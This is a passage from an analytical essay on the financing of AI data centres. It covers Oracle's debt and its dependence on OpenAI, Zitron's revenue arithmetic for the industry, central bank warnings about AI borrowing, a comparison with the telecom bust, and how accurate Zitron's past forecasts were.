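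A rival explanation is that executives fear losing their existing business to a competitor more than they fear overspending. Pichai told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, though he had reason to say so because he was defending his budget to shareholders.

Private messages from before the decision are better evidence. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft put in its first $1 billion the next month. The email became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google. When Scott wrote it, Azure was growing by more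 than 60% a year, so Microsoft had other ways to grow.

Fear of losing existing business can justify spending on AI even if the spending brings no growth. Google Search takes in about $250 billion a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that it makes $100 billion of profit a year, and that a rival's chatbot might take half of this for ten years, a loss of $500 billion. Suppose also that spending an extra $100 billion on AI would prevent the loss. Ignoring interest, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 20%, so Google's managers could decide to spend the money even if they thought the threat was probably imaginary. In general, spending *C* to prevent a loss of *L* is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above *C*/*L*.

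This explanation should not comfort shareholders much more than Zitron's does. In the example, Google spends $100 billion to keep a business it already has. Gerut describes Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and Microsoft as racing to build the most advanced models, and in a race, the more one company spends, the more the others need to spend to be safe. All of them could end up with more data centres than their customers will pay for, even if they all had better ideas for growth.

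## Oracle and the data centres that need customers

If technology companies build too many data centres, Oracle has more to lose than Google, Microsoft or Amazon. It made its name selling databases and business software, and has borrowed heavily to rent computing to AI companies. In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Cyprus Mail (2025). That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current annualised revenue and nearly as much as the $67.4 billion Oracle took in from all its customers in the fiscal year ending in May 2026. In a June post that Rogelberg quotes, Zitron wrote that "Oracle's existence" depends on OpenAI keeping its promise.

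### Oracle's accounts

Zitron's main figures for Oracle are right. Oracle reported that its operations generated $32.0 billion of cash in fiscal 2026 and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. The difference is capital expenditure of $55.7 billion, up from $21.2 billion a year earlier, according to annual report figures cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*. An analysis carried by Euronext put Oracle's debt at $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The same analysis reported that Oracle had signed roughly $260 billion of data centre leases, some of which start in 2027.

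Several of these figures have since risen. Oracle (2026) reported a larger backlog in September, and *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a hostile analysis published in November, gives the newer estimates of debt, commitments and OpenAI's share.

| Oracle | End of May 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted backlog | $638 billion | $664 billion |
| OpenAI's share of the backlog | About half | About 45% |
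| Debt | $129.5 billion | $135 billion |
| Leases signed | $260 billion | $300 billion, including equipment orders |
| S&P credit rating | BBB | BBB− |

S&P Global Ratings lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB− on 9 July, PPC Land reported. The new rating is one step above "junk", the grade at which many funds may no longer hold a company's bonds. (Zitron gave the new rating as BBB but correctly described it as the last step before junk.) S&P had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion on data centres and equipment in fiscal 2027, but Oracle had raised its plan to between $90 billion and $95 billion. According to BondbloX, S&P now forecasts free cash flow of about minus $42 billion in fiscal 2027 and minus $25 billion in fiscal 2028, turning positive by 2029. In its report, quoted by Where's Your Ed At, S&P calls OpenAI "a key credit risk".

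On 20 November, Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract. Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that the company had just sold $20 billion of bonds and shares. Oracle expects positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027, and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. The $20 billion covers less than a third of the $67 billion shortfall that S&P forecasts for the two years. The rest has to come from cash in hand, earlier fundraising or "vendor financing", in which suppliers lend to Oracle or let it pay later. Even if all of that is in place, Oracle has shown only that it can build the data centres, and OpenAI still has to pay to use them.

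Investors were worried before the announcement. Dubitsky reported that on 12 November it cost about 3% a year to insure Oracle's debt against default, up from less than 0.6% a year earlier. Dividing that price by the share of their money that bondholders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. If they would lose 60%, the usual assumption, the chance is 3% ÷ 0.6, or 5%. Investors probably expect a lower chance than this, because the price also includes payment to the insurer for taking the risk. Dubitsky thinks Oracle deserves a rating six steps lower, but S&P gave its new rating a stable outlook, which means S&P does not expect to change the rating soon.

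### If OpenAI stopped paying

OpenAI pays Oracle partly with investors' money, and Oracle has to pay its landlords, chip suppliers and lenders.

| Payment | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|
| Investors to OpenAI | OpenAI has to cut its costs, and computing is the largest of them |
| OpenAI to Oracle | Oracle loses the revenue and can sue a company that is short of cash |
| Oracle to its landlords | Landlords that borrowed to build for Oracle cannot repay their own loans |
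| Oracle to chip suppliers | Suppliers lose orders, and may lose the money they lent Oracle to buy chips |
| Oracle to its bondholders | Oracle defaults |

The first two payments could stop without the others stopping, because Oracle has other income. Renting out computing brought in only 27% of its revenue in fiscal 2026. If OpenAI left after all $260 billion of leases had begun, and nobody else wanted the space, Oracle would owe about $17 billion a year in rent, assuming the leases run for 15 years. Its operations brought in $32 billion of cash in fiscal 2026, though some of that probably came from customers who paid early for chips. In the 12 months to February, they brought in $23.5 billion. After paying the rent, Oracle would have between $6 billion and $15 billion a year left. That estimate is generous because some of the cash already comes from OpenAI.

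On those figures, Oracle would probably survive if it stopped building immediately and could still refinance its bonds as they came due. It could not keep spending $90 billion a year. S&P expects rented computing to provide almost 60% of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028, so OpenAI's failure would do more damage in two years than it would now.

Refinancing would also cost more. Zitron points to Ford, which fell to junk in March 2020 and borrowed the next month at 8.5% to 9.625%, compared with an average of 5.2% on its long-term debt the year before. An extra three percentage points on $135 billion would cost Oracle about $4 billion a year, but only after it had replaced all its old bonds.

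Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, owns about 40% of the company and has pledged 346 million shares as security for personal loans. If the share price fell far enough, lenders could demand more security, and Ellison might have to sell shares, pushing the price down further. Zitron thinks trouble would start below $70 a share, about 60% below the price he used to value the pledged shares, but he acknowledges that he doesn't know the terms of the loans.

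Oracle can lose money even if OpenAI pays every bill. Zitron estimates that the data centres for OpenAI will cost more than $340 billion excluding electricity, more than the whole contract is worth. Landlords and customers bear some of that cost, and the buildings will outlast the contract. But Oracle needs OpenAI to renew or has to find another tenant, and it warns investors in its annual report that customers may not renew.

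### What protects Oracle

In some of Oracle's large AI contracts, customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own, so Oracle does not have to buy them all itself. Verdict reported that this hardware came to $75 billion by May. If one of those customers left, Oracle would have an empty building but no debt for the chips. Oracle has not said how much of the $75 billion came from OpenAI.

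Oracle also has other tenants. Four customers each signed contracts worth more than $8 billion in the three months to May, according to The Next Web. Zitron names Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as sources of Oracle's growth, and dismisses both as following the crowd.

Zitron argues that no company could take over OpenAI's share. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it is short of computing capacity, but its entire computing bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, while OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $15 billion a quarter. Several companies together might be able to take it over. If ChatGPT closed, many of its paying users would move to Claude or Gemini, and Anthropic and Google would need more computing capacity to serve them. The demand from OpenAI's free users and model training would be much harder to replace. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could fill some empty space with their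 own work, but S&P says Oracle has much less work of its own, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*.

Separate companies set up for each project did most of the borrowing for Oracle's OpenAI sites. If a project fails, its lenders can normally claim the building but not Oracle's other assets, though Oracle still owes the rent it has agreed to pay. Oracle's protection is also getting weaker. Zitron reports that investors would finance the Michigan site only after Oracle guaranteed $14 billion of bonds. Dubitsky says an $18 billion loan for another site, in New Mexico, has traded at 90 cents on the dollar.

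Finally, Oracle can build more slowly. It expected 12% of its May backlog to become revenue within a year and another 34% in the two years after that, according to the Miami Herald. The remaining 54% is more than three years away, and Oracle has yet to spend much of the money needed to earn it. If OpenAI got into difficulty next year, Oracle could cancel some chip orders and try to get out of leases on unfinished buildings.

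Zitron thinks Oracle is already building too slowly to earn the $300 billion. In July he wrote that only three of the eight buildings at its site in Abilene, Texas, were running, and that Oracle needed another 6 gigawatts of capacity within a year and a half. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Oracle has since sped up, delivering 0.85 gigawatts between June and August. At that rate, 6 gigawatts would take 21 months, only three months longer than Zitron allowed, though some of the new capacity will have gone to other customers. In November, Oracle said Abilene was nearly complete and that its next large site, in Shackelford County, had all its permits. SemiAnalysis reported that another Oracle site was delayed to 2029 because it had no gas pipeline.

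### Zitron's sum for the whole industry

Zitron makes the same argument about every AI data centre that companies have planned or started. He says that they would together need more than $1.6 trillion of revenue a year. He calculates this from the total power *G*, the overhead *o* for cooling and other equipment, and the yearly revenue *p* from each megawatt of computing.

(*G* ÷ *o*) × *p* = (190,000 megawatts ÷ 1.3) × $12 million ≈ $1.75 trillion

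The 190-gigawatt figure comes from the research firm Sightline Climate. Utility Dive (2026) describes it as the total for 777 large data centres announced since 2024. Zitron used the figure in June in *AI Is Slowing Down*, where he took it "at face value".

The 1.3 accounts for the electricity a data centre uses beyond what its computers need. Zitron's other work implies different values. He says Abilene will draw 1.2 gigawatts to run 824 megawatts of computing, a ratio of 1.46. In Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, he allowed 1.95 gigawatts for every 1.6 gigawatts of chips, a ratio of 1.22. Using these ratios instead gives $1.57 trillion and $1.87 trillion, so the choice doesn't matter much.

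The $12 million also fits Abilene, where Zitron expects Oracle to earn about $10 billion a year from the 824 megawatts. At Abilene's rate, the 7.1 gigawatts that Oracle is building for OpenAI would bring in $59 billion a year, close to the contract's average of $60 billion, so the price is reasonable for that deal. It may be wrong for sites with cheaper chips, and rents could fall if there were a surplus. Zitron sometimes uses a higher price, as in *Don't Look Up*, where the range is $12 million to $14.5 million.

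This is the revenue that data centre owners need. The companies selling AI need more, about $3 trillion if they spend 58% of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. But Meta and Google will use some of the capacity for their own products and pay for it with advertising revenue.

### How much of it anyone can build

The weakest input is the 190 gigawatts, because most of these data centres have only been announced. humanspiral (2026), a forum commenter who quoted Zitron's passage, objected that only 5 gigawatts due in 2026 and 8 gigawatts due in 2027 were under construction. Sightline's own figures support the first number. Of the 16 gigawatts it counted as due in 2026, about 5 were under construction and 11 had only been announced. SemiAnalysis thinks Sightline's figures exaggerate the delays. Estimates of how much is under construction also vary widely. Arnold,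 an analyst at BloombergNEF, counted 23 gigawatts of computing capacity worldwide in September 2025, while MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) put the total at 47 gigawatts that December, which is still only a quarter of 190.

Companies would also have to build much faster than they ever have. A record of nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). At that pace, 190 gigawatts would take more than 30 years. Finishing a quarter of that between 2026 and 2030 would take 9.5 gigawatts a year, about 1.6 times the record, and finishing half would take 19.

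The International Energy Agency also expects many of the projects to fail. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reported that the agency found planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment will slow construction too. The agency expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026).

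That forecast gives a rough idea of how much of the 190 gigawatts could be running by 2030. An extra 515 terawatt-hours a year equals a constant draw of 59 gigawatts. If data centres use two-thirds of their capacity on average, the world would need about 88 gigawatts of new capacity. The agency attributes three-quarters of the growth to AI, so AI would account for about 66 gigawatts, or about a third of the 190. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts a lower share, with companies using only about 25% of the power planned for giant sites.

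The table repeats Zitron's calculation for smaller shares of the pipeline. Its last column assumes that spending on AI computing is $100 billion in 2026, Zitron's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic together. It also assumes that the new sites are full by 2030 and the old ones stay in use.

| Share built | Power, gigawatts | Revenue needed each year | Multiple of 2026 spending | Yearly growth needed to 2030 |
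|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 190 | $1.75 trillion | 17.5 | 108% |
| Half | 95 | $877 billion | 8.8 | 77% |
| A quarter | 47.5 | $438 billion | 4.4 | 52% |

Growth of 52% a year is possible. Zitron's *The AI Demand Bubble* collects bank estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will spend about $197 billion at Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone in 2027. If they do, spending would have to grow by about 40% a year from then until 2030 to fill a quarter of the pipeline. But the money would eventually have to come from customers. At Anthropic's ratio of computing spending to sales, $438 billion of new computing would require about $755 billion of new AI sales. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell about $130 billion a year between them.

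Zitron's calculation for sites already under construction is more useful, because companies are actually spending that money. In *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, he counted 15.2 gigawatts due to open by the end of 2027 and estimated that they would need $157 billion a year. He put demand at that time below $70 billion. By the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic were spending at a rate of about $90 billion a year, if OpenAI was keeping to its plan. If the banks' forecasts are right, the new sites could fill up on time, but they would still depend heavily on two customers.

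### When data centres stay on paper

Each unbuilt project reduces the revenue the industry needs. Zitron argues that companies are building very little of the 190 gigawatts, so he cannot also assume that someone must pay for all of it. He estimated that only 3 gigawatts of computing capacity opened in 2025. At that pace, the industry would never come close to needing $1.6 trillion a year.

But unbuilt projects also mean companies will miss the growth they have promised investors. Oracle can turn its backlog into revenue only by delivering computing, and OpenAI needs that computing to reach its sales forecasts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told investors to expect about $1 trillion of chip sales by the end of 2027. Zitron estimates those chips would need about 40 gigawatts of data centres, and he found only 15.2 gigawatts under construction. If the buildings are late, customers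 will have little reason to keep buying chips at that rate.

The shortage would help companies that already have working data centres. If grid limits stopped most of the pipeline, Oracle would find it easier to replace OpenAI at Abilene, because other AI companies would have few places to go. Companies still building would have to wait longer for revenue, about $8 billion of it for each gigawatt that opens a year late, at Abilene's rate. By Zitron's estimate for Oracle, a gigawatt costs about $48 billion to build. If the builders had already borrowed half of that at 6%, they would owe $1.4 billion in interest for the year before receiving any rent.

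## What central banks and investors say about a bubble

Lenders now supply much of the money for AI data centres, and this has begun to worry central banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures after their recent falls.

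Zitron would agree with all of that. But the Bank also wrote that AI investment had supported global growth, and that the most advanced models had kept getting more capable since July. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, thinks AI investment is helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), but he worries that markets may overvalue the returns or that profits may come late. Similarly, Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, wrote in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that AI "may deliver large productivity gains" but that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

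Central banks write these reports to list what could go wrong, not to forecast a crash. They also have a reason to warn, because the public would blame them far more for missing a crash than for warning of one that never came.

### How much the industry has borrowed

In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), was not very worried about a bust. He said in BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis* that the boom was "not financed by debt", so a bust might cost shareholders money without harming the banks.

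That soon went out of date. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reported that capital expenditure at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed the five companies' combined cash from operations for the first time. Chip makers, by contrast, still pay for their own expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

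Official estimates of the borrowing range from $305 billion to more than $4 trillion because they count different things. The Bank of England's figures in the table come from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), and the US Federal Reserve's come from Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

| What the central bank counted | Amount | Source |
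|---|---|---|
| Bonds the hyperscalers will sell for AI in 2026 | Over $305 billion | Bank of England |
| All debt issued for advanced computing, January to October 2026 | Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
| Public debt for advanced computing not yet repaid | Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Seven large companies' commitments that do not count as debt | Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
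| Hyperscalers' debts and commitments together | Over $4 trillion | Bank of England |

The $680 billion is about five times what borrowers raised in all of 2023. Advanced computing now accounts for 31% of the bonds sold by American non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023.

The $3 trillion is less alarming than it sounds, because most of it is rent and purchases that the companies will pay for over many years in return for buildings, chips and electricity. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the figure from the seven companies' filings and found $1.14 trillion of leases that have yet to start, $1.93 trillion of contracts with suppliers, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. The guarantees are more dangerous, because a company pays them only when another company has failed. They made up about 4% of the total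 in June and about 7% in August, after Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio.

Meta took on such a commitment for its Hyperion data centre without reporting a debt. It sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the cost. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under five leases of four years each. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference. As Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out in an earlier draft, Meta is certain to owe either the rent or the guarantee, yet accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet. He estimates that borrowing this way adds over $5 billion in interest. Lenders to Hyperion are fairly safe as long as Meta is, but the same arrangement would be much riskier with a weaker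 tenant.

By October 2026, the IMF had become more worried. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) listed a fall in AI share prices as one of the three main risks to markets. The IMF had examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, in which companies received about $300 billion of investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for promising $1.4 trillion of future revenue, or 68 cents for each dollar promised. If one of the companies receiving the money got into trouble, its supplier would lose expected sales, its shares would be worth less, and the debt would be less likely to be repaid. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reported that Wu called this a "triple whammy".

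### Investors who expect a fall

Investors who warn of a bubble disagree about what is overpriced. Torsten Slok of Apollo, who thinks investors rather than customers are paying for the boom, has criticised the share prices of the largest companies. In July 2025 he calculated that the ten biggest in the S&P 500 were more expensive relative to expected profits than the top ten had been in the 1990s. Profit forecasts have since risen, and the Fed reported in November 2026 that share prices had fallen relative to expected profits over the previous year but were still historically high. Apollo stands to lose from an AI crash because it agreed in 2025 to buy a majority of a data centre developer.

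Michael Burry thinks the cloud companies overstate their profits by overestimating how long their chips will last. At the end of September 2025, his fund held options that would gain value if shares in Nvidia or the software company Palantir fell. News reports called the Palantir position a $912 million bet, but that was the value of the shares it covered. Burry said he had paid $9.2 million for the position. He closed the fund to outside investors that autumn and, like Zitron, now sells a newsletter.

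Jim Chanos, who made his name betting against the energy company Enron, doubts that sales of AI chips reflect real demand. In October 2025, the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to a tenth of its shares for almost nothing as part of a supply deal. Chanos asked why sellers kept subsidising buyers if demand was infinite. He advises investors on betting against companies, so his business benefits from such doubts.

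In *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, Liaquat Ahamed (2026), a historian of financial crises, called AI's impact "enormous" but said the spending boom left him "genuinely frightened" because it reminded him of America's railway boom of the 1870s. He is selling a new book about the railway boom. His argument, like the other three, would still hold if the models worked well.

### The case for spending more

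Defenders of the spending first cite the growth in sales at Anthropic and Google Cloud. These companies have customers who pay for something they use, which many internet companies in 1999 did not. If Andy Jassy of Amazon and Amy Hood of Microsoft are right that capacity is short, a company that builds less has to turn customers away, and some may never come back. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet also considers investing too little a bigger risk than investing too much.

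Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, gave investors a broader defence a year earlier. He argued that companies were buying AI chips to move ordinary computing onto them because it was cheaper, to improve existing businesses such as advertising with generative AI, and to serve the new market for agents. If he is right, demand for the chips would not disappear if chatbots disappointed. Meta's growth supports his point about advertising.

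These four people have all been paid largely in shares of companies that profit from the boom, and Huang owned more than 3% of Nvidia. Some analysts with less at stake also think prices are reasonable. On 23 November, Morningstar, which sells research to investors, valued Anthropic at $92 a share, 11% above its listing price. It also considered TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, significantly undervalued.

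Van Nieuwerburgh worries about the debt but also sets out an optimistic case, in which demand for computing is strong, models keep improving, governments consider AI strategically important, and the largest companies building data centres are rich enough to survive some mistakes.

Sales growth and full data centres are good evidence of demand today, but builders can still go bankrupt while demand grows quickly. If demand doubles every year while capacity triples, companies that start at full use would be using only (2/3)³, or about 30%, of their capacity after three years. Something like this happened to the telecom companies.

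### The telecom bust

In the late 1990s, the telephone company WorldCom spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would be more than twelvefold growth a year. Traffic was about doubling every year, but companies had laid fibre-optic cable for much faster growth. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one strand at once, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground.

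Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*, described how the telecom boom ended. Companies cut prices to fill empty cables, their revenue no longer covered their interest, and they missed debt payments. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Their suppliers then lost orders, including many they had financed themselves.

| | Telecom | AI |
|---|---|---|
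| Investment a year, as a share of US GDP | 0.8% (average, 1996–2003) | About 2.5% (five companies, 2026) |
| Main sources of money | Bonds, loans and credit from suppliers | Company profits until 2025, with debt growing quickly |
| Value of US shares, as a share of GDP | 132% (2001) | 226% (January 2026) |
| Fall in share prices | Cisco 76%, Corning 92% (January 2000 to December 2002) | No comparable fall so far |
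| What lasts | Fibre, for decades | Buildings and power, about a third of the cost |

The 0.8% comes to roughly $600 billion over eight years, less than the five companies will spend in 2026. Some of their spending is outside the United States or unrelated to AI, so 2.5% is too high for the American AI boom. Van Nieuwerburgh expects an average of 3.6% from 2025 to 2032, but only if companies complete 183 gigawatts of American data centres by then. They would have to complete about 26 gigawatts a year, more than four times the world record.

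Share prices could take a long time to recover. Shares in Cisco, a network equipment maker that survived the bust, did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025. Shares in Corning, which makes fibre, had to rise twelvefold from their price at the end of 2002 to return to their level at the start of 2000.

Global Crossing is the closest parallel to some of today's builders. Sharp (2026) recalled in the investment newsletter *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* that the company raised $1 billion in 2001 and called its network "fully funded". It went bankrupt 221 days later. Oracle has also called its OpenAI contract fully funded, but unlike Global Crossing, it has a large software business to fall back on. CoreWeave, which rents computing to AI companies, has less protection against losses. Thoelcke reported that it had $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity, so a fall of about 4%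 in the value of its assets would wipe out the equity.

The largest builders are much safer. Alphabet and Meta earn enough from advertising to keep paying their lenders if AI demand falls short, although their shareholders could still lose a great deal.

### What a crash would leave behind

Much of Global Crossing's network is still in use, although its shareholders got nothing. Zitron thinks an AI crash would leave less behind, because the chips age quickly and have few other uses. He is mostly right about the age. Fibre laid in 1999 can carry today's traffic with new electronics at each end, but a chip from 2026 will be expensive to run by the early 2030s compared with newer ones. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

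The other third, about $14 billion a gigawatt, goes on buildings and power. A new owner could put better chips in the same building, or use the grid connection for a factory. At the 2026 rate of spending, this third would be about 0.8% of American GDP, the same share as all telecom spending in an average year of the telecom boom. But not all of it would keep its value, because newer chips may need more power and cooling than an old building can supply, and few factories need a gigawatt of electricity in rural Texas.

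Anyone could also keep running an open-weight model after its developer went bankrupt, and a proof or a program written with AI would stay useful. But a model that is no longer updated quickly falls behind newer ones, as GPT-5 did within months. The knowledge of how to train and run models would probably last longer, and employees would take it to their next jobs.

Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton disagrees with the hopeful view for another reason. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, he argued that the railway, electricity and telecom busts left society better off because the owners could not keep all the gains. He doubts that this will happen again with generative AI. Cheap open-weight models are some evidence against him, since a bankrupt developer's rivals cannot stop people from using them.

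### How a fall would reach households and lenders

A fall in share prices would first affect households by reducing their savings. Economists often estimate that people spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. American shares were worth 226% of GDP in January, compared with 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). At that rate, a 20% fall in share prices would reduce spending by up to 1.4% of GDP now, compared with 0.8% in 2001. The true effect would be smaller, because foreigners own some American shares. Gita Gopinath, a former IMF official, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash as bad as the dot-com one would cost American households over $20 trillion and reduce growth by two percentage points.

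Building would slow at the same time. If the five companies halved their capital expenditure, spending would drop by about 1.2% of GDP, though chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea would bear part of that loss. The two effects together could cause a recession, but nobody can say how likely such a fall is.

The Fed found that large American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private lenders and electricity companies. If borrowers behind a tenth of that defaulted and banks lost 40% of what they were owed, the loss would be about $40 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024. Banks have nearly as much capital as they have ever had, and household debt is low relative to GDP by historical standards, so a repeat of 2008 looks unlikely on these figures.

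Other lenders hold the riskier debt. Lichtenberg lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies, which lend investors' money to smaller firms. Savers could therefore lose money on a pension or a bond fund without knowing it had lent to a data centre. Banks lend to many of these funds, and the ECB thinks losses could reach European banks this way even though their direct exposure to AI is small.

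The later effects are much more speculative. Michael Barr, a governor of the Fed, warned that investors may sell more in a panic because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Hedge funds, which have borrowed heavily, might have to sell government bonds to cover losses on AI shares, which would raise interest rates for everyone. In one week of November 2026, companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but that other markets were barely affected.

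The Bank also thinks AI companies' demand for money may already be pushing up interest rates around the world. About 6.5 million British households may see their monthly mortgage payments rise over the next three years, by a median of £100, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). Most of that increase comes from causes other than AI, chiefly energy prices. Those prices could also make an AI crash harder to recover from. In 2001, the Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% to support the economy after the dot-com crash. In late 2026, central banks are raising rates to control inflation, and they might hesitate to cut them so quickly.

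## Zitron's earlier forecasts and how they turned out

When someone asked Zitron how long the AI bubble had left, he answered "No later than Q2 2026". Tsai quotes the exchange from Luu's review of Zitron's forecasts. That quarter ended on 30 June, two days before Zitron posted his CNBC interview, and the boom was still going. OpenAI and Anthropic could still raise money, and the large cloud companies were still increasing their spending. Technology shares fell sharply in one week of November, but Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing so far in the same month.

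### How Luu gathered the predictions

Luu, a programmer who once worked at Google, asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying good or bad ones. He then read or skimmed the posts it linked to and sometimes disagreed with its interpretation of them, usually in Zitron's favour.

Luu also left out predictions that nobody can test. One was that AI will never make progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. Events could disprove that but never confirm it. Another, that a company would have to start selling subscriptions, had no date. He did not score false statements about the present, such as claims that models had stopped improving. He judged Zitron "wrong on roughly everything" that remained. Heer (2026) noted in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* that the failed predictions run up to November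 2025. Luu found most later ones untestable or not yet due.

These forecasts are not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of all Zitron's forecasts failed. ChatGPT may have picked the boldest and most discussed ones, and Luu removed the near-certainties, which would have been easy successes. Luu worked alone and expects his review to contain errors. He has already corrected one, after a reader pointed out that a forecast he had read as being about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

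Luu is also hostile to Zitron's reasoning. After 90 seconds, he turned off the first Zitron talk he tried, and he compares Zitron to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who began predicting imminent mass famine in 1968 and continued to do so. But Luu doesn't work at an AI laboratory, and he has rated another technology forecaster, Steve Yegge, favorably. Zitron's posts are public, so readers can check the main examples.

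### Gemini, Cursor and OpenAI's revenue

Google wanted 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025, PYMNTS's *Google Wants 500 Million Gemini AI Users by Year’s End* reported. Luu quotes Zitron calling this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", by which he meant Sundar Pichai. Gemini had 450 million monthly users in July 2025 and more than 650 million by October, according to figures Willison (2026) quotes. It ended the year with 750 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it had 900 million by May 2026, and Google announced a billion in August.

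These figures may overstate how many people choose to use Gemini. Willison wondered whether Google was counting people who only came across it inside Gmail or Google Docs, and DX Today, a technology podcast, complained that people repeated the billion figure without asking what it included. Zitron had raised a similar doubt in April 2025, when his *Reality Check* explained away Gemini's 350 million users by pointing out that Google had begun replacing Google Assistant with it. That was a reasonable objection to the number as a measure of popularity, but it was also a reason to expect the number to keep rising, since Google could keep putting Gemini in front of more people.

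Zitron was just as wrong about Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. Investors valued the company at about $10 billion when MBI Deep Dives' *Cursor's Conundrum* discussed his essay "AI is a Money Trap". According to Luu's summary, Zitron said Cursor was dying and would sell at a fire-sale price, and that even $10 billion was not plausible. In 2026, Cursor's founders agreed to sell it to Elon Musk's xAI for $60 billion.

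That price doesn't prove that Cursor is worth $60 billion. It was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue, which Ding puts at $2 billion in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*. Ding thinks that xAI wanted a successful product to show investors before SpaceX's stock market listing, and that Cursor needed computing power and a model developer that did not compete with it. Cursor therefore had a real weakness, but Zitron had said nobody would pay much for it, and xAI was not the only interested party. In the same week, Cursor was closing a funding round at a valuation of $50 billion, and investors had offered more money than it wanted.

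The third forecast was about revenue. In *Reality Check*, Zitron attacked The Information for printing OpenAI's projections, which he called "ridiculous, obscene and fantastical".

| Year | OpenAI's projection in April 2025, $ billion | Outcome or latest figure, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 13.07 |
| 2026 | 29 | About 35, if sales hold at November's level |
| 2027 | 54 | Not yet known |
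| 2028 | 86 | OpenAI now projects 113 |
| 2029 | 125 | Not yet known |

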